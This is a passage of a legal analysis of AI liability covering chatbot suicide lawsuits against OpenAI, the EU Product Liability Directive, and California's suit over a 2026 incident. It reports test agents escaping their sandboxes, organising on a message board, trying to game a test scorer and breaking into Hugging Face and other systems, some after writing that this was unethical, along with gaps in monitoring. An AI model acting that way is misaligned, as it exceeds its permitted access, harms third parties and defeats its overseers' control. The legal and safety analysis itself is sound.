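The result also depends on what the developer has already done. A milder safeguard might display a helpline number and let the conversation continue. It would prevent four of the six injuries, cost the same to run and cause each user 50 cents' worth of annoyance, for a net gain of 40 − 5 − 0.5 = $34.5 million. A developer that already shows the number can object that ending conversations would prevent only two further injuries, worth $20 million. The table gives the net yearly gain from ending conversations from each starting point.

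| Value of one interruption | Gain compared with no safeguard | Gain compared with a helpline message |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $54 million | $19.5 million |
| $30 | $25 million | −$9.5 million |
| $100 | −$45 million | −$79.5 million |

At $30, if the only alternative was to end the conversations, a developer with no safeguard should have ended them, but a developer that already displays the helpline number has done enough. OpenAI is closer to the second developer, so its hundred or more recommendations to seek help matter to the design claim as well as to causation.

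Nobody buys or sells uninterrupted conversations, so v has no market price, and judges don't ask jurors to put a figure on it. Jurors form an impression of its value, which will depend on the user they imagine. A student who has to rephrase a question about Hamlet loses a few seconds. Someone in despair who has confided in a chatbot may lose much more when it stops replying, and may even come to harm. If the interruptions caused two grave injuries a year, the safeguard would prevent a net four injuries instead of six, and the break-even value of v would fall from $55 to $35.

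A developer can also make the classifier more or less sensitive, with the same trade-off as in a robot's safety filter, so each setting is in effect another alternative design. The developer had to choose a setting for all users, while a plaintiff who knows how one user died can pick the setting that would have saved him.

### The coordinated cases

In Raine, no court has yet weighed the design's risks against its usefulness. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate Raine with 11 other lawsuits against OpenAI, and put all 12 on hold until a trial judge could take over (MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026)). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises the motion for coordination, which described eight of the cases. Five of the eight concerned deaths, of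 people aged 16 to 48, and only two involved minors, so age checks and parental controls would not have helped most of these users.

The plaintiffs in the coordinated cases complain of rushed testing and of a "sycophantic design" that tends to agree with whatever the user believes. They say this design reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). This claim would be hard to place on either side of Conway's line, because developers produce an agreeable manner through training, which is a design choice, but users encounter it only as words. The alternative design is also less definite than a cut-off. The plaintiffs would have to describe a less agreeable chatbot and show that it would have been as useful to everyone else.

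The litigation has moved slowly since. Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026), and the cases were still undecided when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) on 1 December. On 14 October, eight state attorneys general also announced separate lawsuits against OpenAI that share large identical passages, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). Different courts may now value the same interruption differently.

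### Punishing the company that did the sum

Past cases suggest that it is risky for a developer to do this calculation itself before release and keep a record of it. In 1973 Edward Ivey, an engineer at General Motors, estimated what deaths in fuel-tank fires were costing the company. He multiplied 500 deaths a year by $200,000 each, divided by 41 million cars, and got about $2.40 a car. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury saw his memo in a case brought by six people who had been burned in a Chevrolet Malibu. The plaintiffs said that a safer design would have cost $8.59 a car. The jury awarded them $4.9 billion, nearly all of it in punitive damages, which the judge later cut to about $1 billion.

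On Ivey's figures, the omission passes Hand's test because $8.59 is more than $2.40. It fails if a life is valued at more than about $700,000, so the jury could simply have concluded that Ivey's value was too low. The economist W. Kip Viscusi asked whether juries would treat a company more leniently if it used a better value.

In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), Viscusi gave nearly 500 jury-eligible adults written accounts of a car company whose design had led to fatal fires. In some versions, the company had weighed the cost of a safer design against the lives it would save, and Viscusi varied the value it had placed on a life. The mock jurors punished companies that had done such an analysis more heavily than those that had not, and they tended to set higher awards when the company had used a higher value. Viscusi suggests that the figure acts as an anchor, so jurors who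 read that a company valued a life at several million dollars think in millions when they choose a punishment.

The mock jurors responded individually to short written cases, without deliberating and with no judge to reduce the award, so their answers are a better guide to jurors' first reactions than to what a defendant finally pays. Still, they were hardest on the companies that had compared the burden of a precaution with the expected loss, even though Hand's inequality requires that comparison.

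A failure set with the rule "The chatbot must never encourage suicide" would read well in court. But a safeguard needs a threshold, and choosing one means deciding how many injuries to accept in return for how many interruptions. A developer that wrote down the table above and then chose the helpline message would have a record that it accepted two grave injuries a year because it judged the burden of preventing them too great. A plaintiff's lawyer would show that record to the jury. The cautious course for the company is to publish the absolute rule and keep no record of how it chose the threshold, which leaves engineers and outside reviewers without the most useful part of the specification.

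Monitoring creates the same problem, since the Raines can cite 377 flagged messages only because OpenAI was monitoring for them. Viscusi later argued, in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (2015), that the courts' hostility to risk analysis had contributed to the poor safety culture behind General Motors' faulty ignition switches. He proposed that companies use the value of a statistical life that American regulators use, then about $9 million, and that the law protect their analyses in return. This would help with the value of an injury, but regulators have no comparable figure for v, the value of an interruption.

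### The European version

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly makes software, including AI systems, a product, which settles the question that took up much of Garcia. It covers medically recognised harm to psychological health as well as death and physical injury. But its recitals exclude information, such as the content of an e-book, so European courts may still have to draw Conway's line between a chatbot's design and its words.

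A product is defective under the Directive if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect, or that EU or national law requires. This resembles the consumer-expectations test, except that "entitled" makes the standard what the public may demand, regardless of what people actually expect, so a chatbot's bad reputation would not excuse it. The court must consider how people will foreseeably use the product, the needs of the group it is meant for and the effects of any ability to keep learning after release. The claimant does not have to prove a reasonable alternative design, but could still use one to show how much safety was possible. A better product or a later update isn't enough to prove a defect.

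European claimants also get help with evidence. Once they have presented a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that a defect is likely.

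These provisions change the incentive that Viscusi identified but do not remove it. The Directive provides for compensation, not punitive damages, so a frank internal analysis is less likely to multiply the damages a company owes, but the disclosure rules make the analysis more likely to reach the court. The presumption for breaches of safety requirements gives legislators and regulators a direct part in specifying failure states. When they prohibit an outcome in advance, the claimant no longer has to persuade a judge that the public was entitled to protection from it.

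### Dean Ball's objections

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who helped write the US government's AI Action Plan of 2025, thinks liability is a poor way to govern AI in general. He accepts a narrow role for tort law, but thinks it is already overused and burdens businesses everywhere. He thinks judges and juries should not decide highly technical questions. He also doubts that the threat of lawsuits makes companies safer, and cites empirical research to support this. Finally, he expects legal categories to expand, so that if legislators created liability only for catastrophes, lawyers would soon find ways to describe ordinary harms as catastrophic.

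Ball would rely much more on contracts, in which developers and customers agree in advance who bears which risk. He has also suggested that companies that follow an industry standard should have an effective safe harbour from liability, which he recognises would require a statute.

Defenders of liability usually reply that an AI system may injure bystanders who have never dealt with its developer and so have no contract with it. Either the victim or the developer must bear the loss, and leaving it with the victim is as much a policy choice as making the developer pay. The developer can usually prevent the injury at lower cost. Litigation costs, which Ball also complains about, burden victims at least as much as companies, and defenders of liability would rather make lawsuits cheaper than abolish them. They concede that liability is an imperfect incentive, especially for very rare disasters,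 but think that making developers pay for harm is still among the better tools available.

Some of these defenders are willing to let contract law govern harm to users. That position is uncomfortable in Garcia and Raine, where both boys were users. OpenAI relies on the terms that Adam Raine accepted, but American law generally lets minors cancel their contracts, and Section 18 of the same Restatement prevents sellers of new products from using disclaimers to bar personal injury claims. The parents who are suing did not agree to the chatbot's role in their sons' lives. Shamblin and most of the other people in the coordinated cases were adults, and for them Ball's approach would make far more depend on terms that few users read.

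Under present law, a company can offer its compliance with an industry standard as evidence of reasonable care, but the jury can disagree. Ball's safe harbour would take that power away from the jury. His criticism of juries has some force here, because a verdict for the Raines would establish that one design was defective but not how sensitive a classifier should be. An industry standard could specify the setting, but whoever wrote it would have to decide how much harm an interruption does. A company that ends a conversation risks losing a customer, while a company in a safe harbour pays nothing for the injury. Companies would therefore have a financial reason to rate the harm of interruptions highly and choose a weak safeguard. Supporters of liability are more receptive to a variant that Ball also suggests, in which public authorities oversee the private bodies that set the standard.

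## California against OpenAI: was the Hugging Face attack foreseeable?

California's lawsuit against OpenAI arose from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a break-in that physically hurt nobody, whereas Garcia and Raine each began with a death. The state alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", a claim about what OpenAI could have known beforehand. Whether it was foreseeable depends on the facts and on how specifically the attack is described.

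### What happened in July 2026

Most of the facts come from two reports published on 26 August 2026, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models. It sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to work at OpenAI for six days.

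OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. In its test, ExploitGym, an agent has to use a known flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that was not supposed to have internet access. To see what the models could do, OpenAI ran them without many of the safeguards in its public products. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

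The weak point was a service from which the agents installed software. All the sandboxes shared it, and it had its own internet connection. On 12 May, during training, an agent left a note on the service asking other agents for a missing file. On 26 May an agent used the service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both the messages and the internet access in late May, but the people who later handled the security response did not know about the messages or understand their significance. On 4 July heavy use by agents brought the service down. Testing resumed after the security team closed one route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the agents' messages.

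By the evening of 8 July the agents had a new message board. METR counted about 1,200 agents on it, and more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Many of these agents were stuck on tasks that had no solution. OpenAI later found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But some had read the research paper describing the test, and their written reasoning shows that they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained each flag. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the scorer worked rather than to steal answers, while Hugging Face's investigators described it as an attempt to obtain answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how the flags were obtained,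 so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

On 9 July an agent broke into an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. The next day agents found Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and on 11 July they used previously unknown software flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents took part. METR examined 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack started, and found that over 90% quickly joined in. Many did so after writing that the attack was outside their task or unethical, although a few refused. The attack ended on 13 July, when Hugging Face cut off their access.

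OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, gained full control of at least one, and took some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). They then turned to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster.

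Accounts of how OpenAI found out about the attack conflict. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to OpenAI's August account, its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and notified the company. According to California's complaint, OpenAI claimed that it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. METR did not examine this point, and its agreement with OpenAI excluded the safeguards and most of what happened before July. Its investigators also had to rely on AI models to read most of the 1,300 transcripts. METR's findings are therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but little evidence of what OpenAI's staff could have anticipated, for which the best public evidence is OpenAI's own account.

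### The state's case

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with exploitable flaws and without proper oversight. It alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, failed to follow its own policies, and misled the public by promising secure sandboxes and constant monitoring. It also alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked other targets, including a foreign government's health information database. No court has ruled on any of these allegations.

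The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The gap matters for the claim that OpenAI misled the public. It matters less for foreseeability unless the state can show when the incidents happened and when OpenAI learned of them, since OpenAI could not have acted in June on an escape that nobody discovered until August.

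OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit seems to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also pointed to the detailed reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. His first point could hurt OpenAI in court, because it is hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen the problem if every major lab had identified it before July.

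The suit relies on public nuisance law and California's Unfair Competition Law. A public nuisance is an interference with a right that a community or a large number of people share, such as a blocked road or a polluted river. California's courts have applied the idea much more widely. In People v. ConAgra (2017), an appeal court held paint companies liable for lead paint in old homes because they had promoted it for indoor use while knowing it was hazardous. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To show that a practice is fraudulent, the state must prove that it was likely to deceive the public, but does not have to prove that any customer lost money.

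Neither claim is for negligence, so California does not have to prove that OpenAI owed Hugging Face a duty of care, or that Hugging Face suffered a kind of loss that negligence law compensates. This helps the state considerably, because Hugging Face's losses were apparently economic, like those of the company in Ramakrishnan's example of the intruding model. Foreseeability still matters, because a judge is more likely to find a practice unfair, or an interference unreasonable, if the company could have foreseen the danger. The state also uses foreseeability to answer what it calls "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI, in which the machine gets the blame and the company looks like another victim.

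The remedies also differ from those in a negligence case. California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. It also wants OpenAI to give up any resulting profits and pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. They could be far higher if each misleading statement to each user counted separately. An order to remove the danger would probably affect OpenAI more. It would also put the judge in an unusual position, because somebody would have to write down in advance what OpenAI's agents must never do.

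A public interest law nonprofit had already sued OpenAI over the attack in a California court, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. The attack fell below the threshold in SB 53, California's law on the most capable models, and OpenAI itself interprets the limits in its safety framework. Legal claims over the attack therefore rely mostly on general laws on nuisance and business practices.

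### Foreseeability in a negligence case

If Hugging Face or anyone else sued OpenAI for negligence, foreseeability would come up three times. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) explains how American courts handle each.

Foreseeability first comes up when the judge decides whether the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty of care. Most state courts treat it as a factor in that decision, often the most important one. A few, including those of Arizona and Wisconsin, have removed it from this stage because they think such fact-dependent questions belong to the jury. The remaining courts disagree about what has to be foreseeable. Most look at the particular plaintiff's injury or risk, while a handful ask only whether the defendant's type of conduct creates some general range of harm. California's Supreme Court has favoured the broader approach since Ballard v. Uribe (1986), when it told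 judges to consider the category of conduct and the kind of harm rather than one plaintiff's injury.

The jury then weighs the three factors in Judge Hand's inequality to decide whether the defendant breached the duty. The exact injury need not be foreseeable. Abungu borrows an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. Although they owe very different damages, they were equally careless.

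OpenAI's own account contains much of the evidence on breach of duty. The company already used monitors that read its models' written reasoning on much of its training and most of its internal coding work, but not on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In a later experiment, adding ChatGPT's production instructions and surrounding software made the models less likely to compromise infrastructure during the test, in some cases by a factor of at least 100. OpenAI therefore had precautions that it knew how to use. But it improved its monitors after the attack to catch this type of behaviour, so the monitors available in July might have done worse. Testing with every production safeguard switched on would also have defeated part of the purpose, which was to find out what the models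 could do without them.

Finally, the jury decides whether the breach was a proximate cause of the injury, meaning that the two are connected closely enough for liability to be fair. A careless defendant is not liable if the harm was not among the risks that made the conduct careless. A hunter who hands a loaded gun to a child is responsible if the child shoots someone, but not if the child drops the gun on someone's foot.

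At each stage OpenAI might point out that the leaders who dealt with the July outage had not heard about the message board. This would be a weak defence, because the law generally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work. What one team observed in late May would therefore count as OpenAI's knowledge even if the team never passed it on.

### The fireworks, the oil and the rat

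Three old cases show that whether a harm seems foreseeable depends heavily on how it is described. In Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad (1928), a guard helping a man onto a moving train dislodged a parcel wrapped in newspaper. It contained fireworks, which exploded, and some scales further down the platform fell on Helen Palsgraf. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that the railroad owed her no duty, because nothing about the parcel suggested danger to someone so far away. Judge William Andrews dissented, arguing that people owe a duty of care to everyone and that the jury should decide whether an injury is too remote. Palsgraf's injury is a freak accident if the description is "a guard knocks a newspaper parcel out of a passenger's arms", but an ordinary one if it is "a railroad's careless handling of passengers injures someone on the platform".

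The Wagon Mound was a ship that leaked furnace oil into Sydney Harbour in 1951. The oil drifted to a wharf where men were welding. About two days later, hot metal ignited cotton waste floating in the oil, and the fire badly damaged the wharf. In 1961 the Privy Council in London, then Australia's highest court of appeal, ruled that the ship's operators did not have to pay for the fire. They could have foreseen that oil would foul the wharf, but the trial judge had found that they could not have known it would burn on water. Because fire was a different kind of harm from fouling, being liable for the fouling did not make them liable for the fire.

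The owners of two ships damaged in the same fire then brought their own case, with different evidence about what the Wagon Mound's engineer should have known. The Privy Council found that this fire was foreseeable. The risk was small, but a reasonable engineer would not have ignored it when he could have prevented it just by closing a valve. This second decision, usually called The Wagon Mound (No. 2), also resembles California's suit because the shipowners sued in nuisance as well as negligence. The Privy Council held that foreseeability limited the damages in both. That ruling does not bind a court in San Francisco, where California is mainly seeking an order and penalties rather than damages.

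In the third case, United Novelty v. Daniels (1949), a young man in Mississippi was cleaning a coin-operated machine with gasoline in a small room where a gas heater was burning. A rat ran out of the machine with gasoline on its fur, caught fire at the heater and ran back to the machine, which exploded and killed him. His employer could hardly have foreseen a burning rat, but the state's Supreme Court upheld the verdict against it. The danger of using gasoline near an open flame was obvious, and it did not matter what carried the flame to the gasoline.

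The attack on Hugging Face can also be described at three levels of detail. The table lists predictions of how a court would probably answer if foreseeability were disputed in a negligence case.

| Level | Description of the harm | Foreseeable? |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | An AI agent with hacking skills enters a computer that it has no permission to use | Almost certainly |
| Middle | Agents taking a hacking test escape from their sandbox and break into another company's systems to cheat | Probably |
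| Narrow | About 700 agents organise on a secret message board and use unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software to investigate a scoring check that does not exist | Almost certainly not |

A plaintiff could easily defend the broad description. OpenAI ran the test because it thought its models might be capable of dangerous hacking, and the state alleges that the company had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

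The narrow description, like that of the burning rat, is accurate, and nobody could have predicted the events in such detail, but most courts would not require anyone to have done so.

The evidence for the middle description is mixed. OpenAI knew that models cheat on tests, a problem it illustrates with an example from a decade ago, and one of its teams knew by late May that agents had reached the internet without permission. But the published timeline includes no attack on an outside company before July. OpenAI's lawyers could compare the company to the ship's operators in the first Wagon Mound case, and argue that it foresaw damage to its own systems, like the outage of 4 July, but not a break-in at somebody else's. California alleges that agents were already misusing other companies' resources in the weeks before the attack. If the state proves that, the comparison fails. Even if it cannot,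 the second Wagon Mound case suggests that a small risk is enough where the precaution costs little, and a court could reasonably regard extending existing monitors to a hacking test as inexpensive. On the published facts, the attack was probably foreseeable in the sense that negligence law requires.

After the event, each side in court proposes the level of generality that suits its case. A control engineer would not have to argue about this, because the specifier chooses the level when writing the failure set. If that set contains the state "an agent in a closed test has reached the internet", the system had already failed on 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

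### Unpredictable by design

AI agents make this argument more common, because developers can often say truthfully that they did not expect what an agent did. The less predictable a system is, the easier it is to show that nobody could have foreseen the particular harm it caused, even if everyone knew the system was unpredictable. A doctrine meant to protect people from blame for freak accidents could then reward companies for building systems that cause them. Under Rane's reading of the haystack case, developers could not use this excuse.

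Abungu goes further and disputes that unpredictability is simply a fact about the technology. On this view it results from "abstraction choices", meaning design decisions in which developers give up transparency and direct control in return for better performance. Since the developers made these choices, Abungu thinks it unfair to let them rely on the consequences as a defence. The article has a three-part proposal for personal injuries caused by highly autonomous agents:

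1. Where the existing law on foreseeability already favours injured people, courts should leave it alone.
2. When deciding on duty, judges should reason in broad categories. They should accept, for example, that agents may foreseeably injure people through malfunction, misuse or misalignment, which means pursuing aims that their developers did not intend.
3. At the breach and proximate cause stages, juries should keep examining the facts of each case closely, so that liability does not spread too far.

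The main change is in the second part of the proposal. A judge who requires the particular chain of events to have been foreseeable can end a case before a jury hears it, which Abungu considers the most urgent problem. The proposal would change less in states whose courts already judge foreseeability by category.

Two other legal scholars whom Abungu discusses reach similar conclusions. Gabriel Weil accepts that foreseeability is very uncertain for some failures, such as complex misalignment or misuse by criminals. Weil wants courts to hold developers liable if they could have anticipated the general risk, even if the specific harm surprised them. Weil would apply this test to proximate cause rather than duty. Maarten Herbosch argues that negligence law can cope with AI if courts make targeted refinements, because a plaintiff needs to show only that a reasonable developer or user could have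 foreseen the category of harm. All three would use something like the broad or middle description in the table. Matthew van der Merwe and colleagues point out, however, that it is unclear how courts will decide which injuries were unforeseeable.

One objection to Abungu's argument from choice is that an AI developer's only real choice may be whether to build the model at all. A carmaker that leaves out a guard could usually have fitted one, but nobody knows how to build a model that is as capable as the leading ones and whose behaviour people can fully understand and predict. If the only real choice is whether to build the model, the argument comes close to making developers liable for whatever the model does. The Hugging Face attack is a stronger example for Abungu, because OpenAI could have made the choices that mattered differently without understanding how the model reasoned. It decided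 which safeguards to switch off, which service the sandboxes would share and which tests to monitor. But the attack caused no personal injury, so Abungu's proposal would not cover it.

The usual worry about relaxing the foreseeability requirement is that liability would have no limit. In Ultramares v. Touche (1931), a case about careless accountants, Cardozo warned against liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Software makes the class very large. California claims that a future loss of control could endanger any product or service that relies on a computer system or an internet connection. This claim helps the state show foreseeability because it places Hugging Face within the zone of danger that Cardozo required in Palsgraf, but in a suit for damages it would also place almost every business in the world there.

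Courts have other ways to limit liability. After a huge gas leak near Los Angeles, California's Supreme Court held in 2019 that local businesses could not recover purely economic losses in negligence, even though such losses were foreseeable. The court was concerned that it had no clear way to decide which businesses could sue. Abungu's proposal has a similar limit because it covers only personal injury, and it also relies on juries to examine breach and proximate cause closely. These limits would exclude the most far-fetched claims. Covering only personal injury would also exclude most of the harm that a hacking agent is likely to do, unless the computers it breaks into control something like a hospital ward or a power grid.

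### Judging after the event

Everyone who decides whether the attack was foreseeable will already know that it happened. People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how likely it looked beforehand, an error psychologists call hindsight bias.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how this affects judgments of negligence. Participants considered whether a city should pay for a precaution against a flood that might damage riverside property. One group reviewed the evidence as if at an administrative hearing before any flood, and 24% thought a flood likely enough to justify the precaution. Another group reviewed parallel evidence as if at a trial after a flood, and 57% found the city negligent for not taking the precaution. A third group also judged the city after the flood, but their instructions warned them about hindsight and asked them to consider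 how else things could have turned out. Their answers did not differ significantly from the second group's.

So most people judging afterwards would have found against the city for a choice that most people would have made beforehand. The participants were not real jurors and did not hear lawyers argue both sides, but the failure of the warning is discouraging, because a warning is about all a judge can offer a jury.

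Hindsight clearly affects the evidence against OpenAI. The company concedes that "with the benefit of hindsight" it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals. The note of 12 May, in which one agent asked others for a file, now looks like the first step towards an attack by 700 agents. At the time, it was one odd event in a training run that must have produced many others, most of which probably led to nothing.

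How much hindsight bias matters depends on which precaution OpenAI should have taken. Suppose, using invented figures, that an attack on an outside company would cause $20 million of damage and that investigating an odd signal properly costs $50,000. By Hand's inequality, the investigation is worthwhile if its chance of preventing the attack is above 50,000 / 20,000,000, or 0.25%. Someone judging beforehand might put that chance at 1% and someone judging afterwards at 20%, but both would conclude that OpenAI should have investigated. If the precaution is instead to stop all testing for a month, at a cost of $2 million, the threshold rises to 10% and the two observers disagree. Hindsight bias is therefore a better defence for a company accused of not halting its research than for one accused of not following up a report from its own staff.

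California's Evidence Code gives defendants some protection against hindsight by preventing plaintiffs from using safety improvements made after an event to prove negligence or other culpable conduct. OpenAI now requires monitoring of the reasoning in all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It also expects staff to pause the activity behind any alert of the highest severity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In Kaplow's terms, this replaces a standard with a rule, because staff no longer have to judge how worrying a severe alert is before they act on it. California could not use these changes to prove that OpenAI should have had them in July.

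Records made at the time are a better protection, because they show what people thought before they knew the outcome. If the team that noticed the agents in late May wrote that the behaviour was dangerous and nobody acted, the state will have a strong case that does not depend on hindsight. If the team described it as a curiosity, OpenAI can argue that careful people looked at the evidence and saw no threat. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports California's allegation that the company has answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of messages sent outside the company. The state may not yet have the internal messages from May, which could settle much of the argument.

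## California's SB 53: a statutory threshold that the attack did not meet

California sued OpenAI under general laws on nuisance and business practices, although it has a law specifically for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. That law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), requires developers to report certain incidents to the state, but officials concluded that the attack on Hugging Face was not one of them. Comparing SB 53 with a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 helps explain their conclusion.

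### "Critical harm" in the vetoed bill

In August 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost above $100 million. Developers would have had to guard against "critical harm", which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defines as any of four outcomes:

1. A chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon causes mass casualties.
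2. Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, which a model carries out or gives precise instructions for, cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.
3. A model acting with limited human oversight does something that would be a crime if a person did it, and causes mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.
4. Some other grave harm to public safety and security occurs that is of "comparable severity".

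The $500 million figure is a rule in Kaplow's sense, because a developer knows it before acting. "Comparable severity" is a standard, and "mass casualties" is in effect one too, because the bill left it undefined. A catch-all like the fourth item helps legislators who know their list is incomplete. But an engineer could not have turned it into a failure set without guessing what a court would later consider comparable.

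The duty attached to these harms changed during drafting. In June 2024, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), the bill required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final text required "reasonable care", the test from negligence law. This standard was easier for developers to meet because it depended on what they did rather than on what they could show about their models. A court would have considered the quality of the developer's written safety protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer investigated the risks. None of these factors was conclusive, so following industry practice would not have been a complete defence.

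The committee called the requirements "not onerous" and noted that developers already claimed to do much of what the bill would require, but it also said the terminology needed further refinement. Eight of California's members of Congress opposed the bill, writing to Newsom that its concerns were "hypothetical", Mission Local reports. OpenAI and other large companies argued that the bill would chill the AI economy, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

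Newsom mainly objected to which systems the bill covered. In his veto message, quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), he argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill did not account for whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

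### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Wiener's second attempt became SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law mostly requires disclosure. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, choose its own capability thresholds and comply with what it has published. A complaint about OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex model concerns this duty to comply.

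The Act replaces "critical harm" with "catastrophic risk". Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a risk is catastrophic only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The risk is foreseeable and material.
- The developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model would materially contribute to the harm.
- The harm would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cost more than $1 billion in damaged or lost property.
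- The harm arises from a single incident.
- In that incident, the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

SB 53 doubles SB 1047's damage threshold, replaces "mass casualties" with a number, and drops the catch-all. Developers therefore have a much clearer idea of what the law covers. The numbers are somewhat arbitrary. In July 2025, the bill's threshold was more than 100 deaths, according to an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

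The single-incident condition could matter a great deal for software. Suppose that copies of one model break into 30 companies over a month and do $40 million of damage to each. The total is $1.2 billion, but it crosses the threshold only if a court treats the break-ins as one incident. SB 1047 expressly counted a "series of cyberattacks", at least on critical infrastructure.

The word "foreseeable" brings one of the three tort tests into what otherwise looks like a rule. Oddly, it also means that if a model caused $2 billion of damage in a way nobody could have anticipated, its developer could argue that no catastrophic risk, as the Act defines it, had existed.

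The Act excludes risk from three sources: information that people could find in much the same form outside an AI model, such as in a textbook; lawful activity by the federal government; and harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. According to the Assembly committee's 2025 analysis, a fall in the value of equity also does not count as lost property. If a break-in wiped $2 billion off a company's share price and destroyed $10 million worth of data, only the $10 million would count.

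Developers do not have to report incidents involving models trained with 10²⁶ operations or fewer, although the Act encourages them to. After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its test logs and found three cases in which its models had entered real organisations' systems. Kyla Guru, an Anthropic policy manager, told legislators that one of the models involved was not a frontier model.

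### Incidents that require an injury

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Act recognises four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training produces), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
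2. Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
3. A loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception does not count if it happens in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and it must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

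The first item does not cover the attack because nobody was hurt. OpenAI's agents did gain administrator access to one of the company's research clusters, but the item would not apply even if that access had let them reach any weights.

The attack meets part of the definition behind the second item, because the agents carried out a cyberattack without supervision and evaded their developer's control. But the harm was far below the threshold. Even $1 million of damage to each of 50 Hugging Face servers would total $50 million, or 5% of the $1 billion required.

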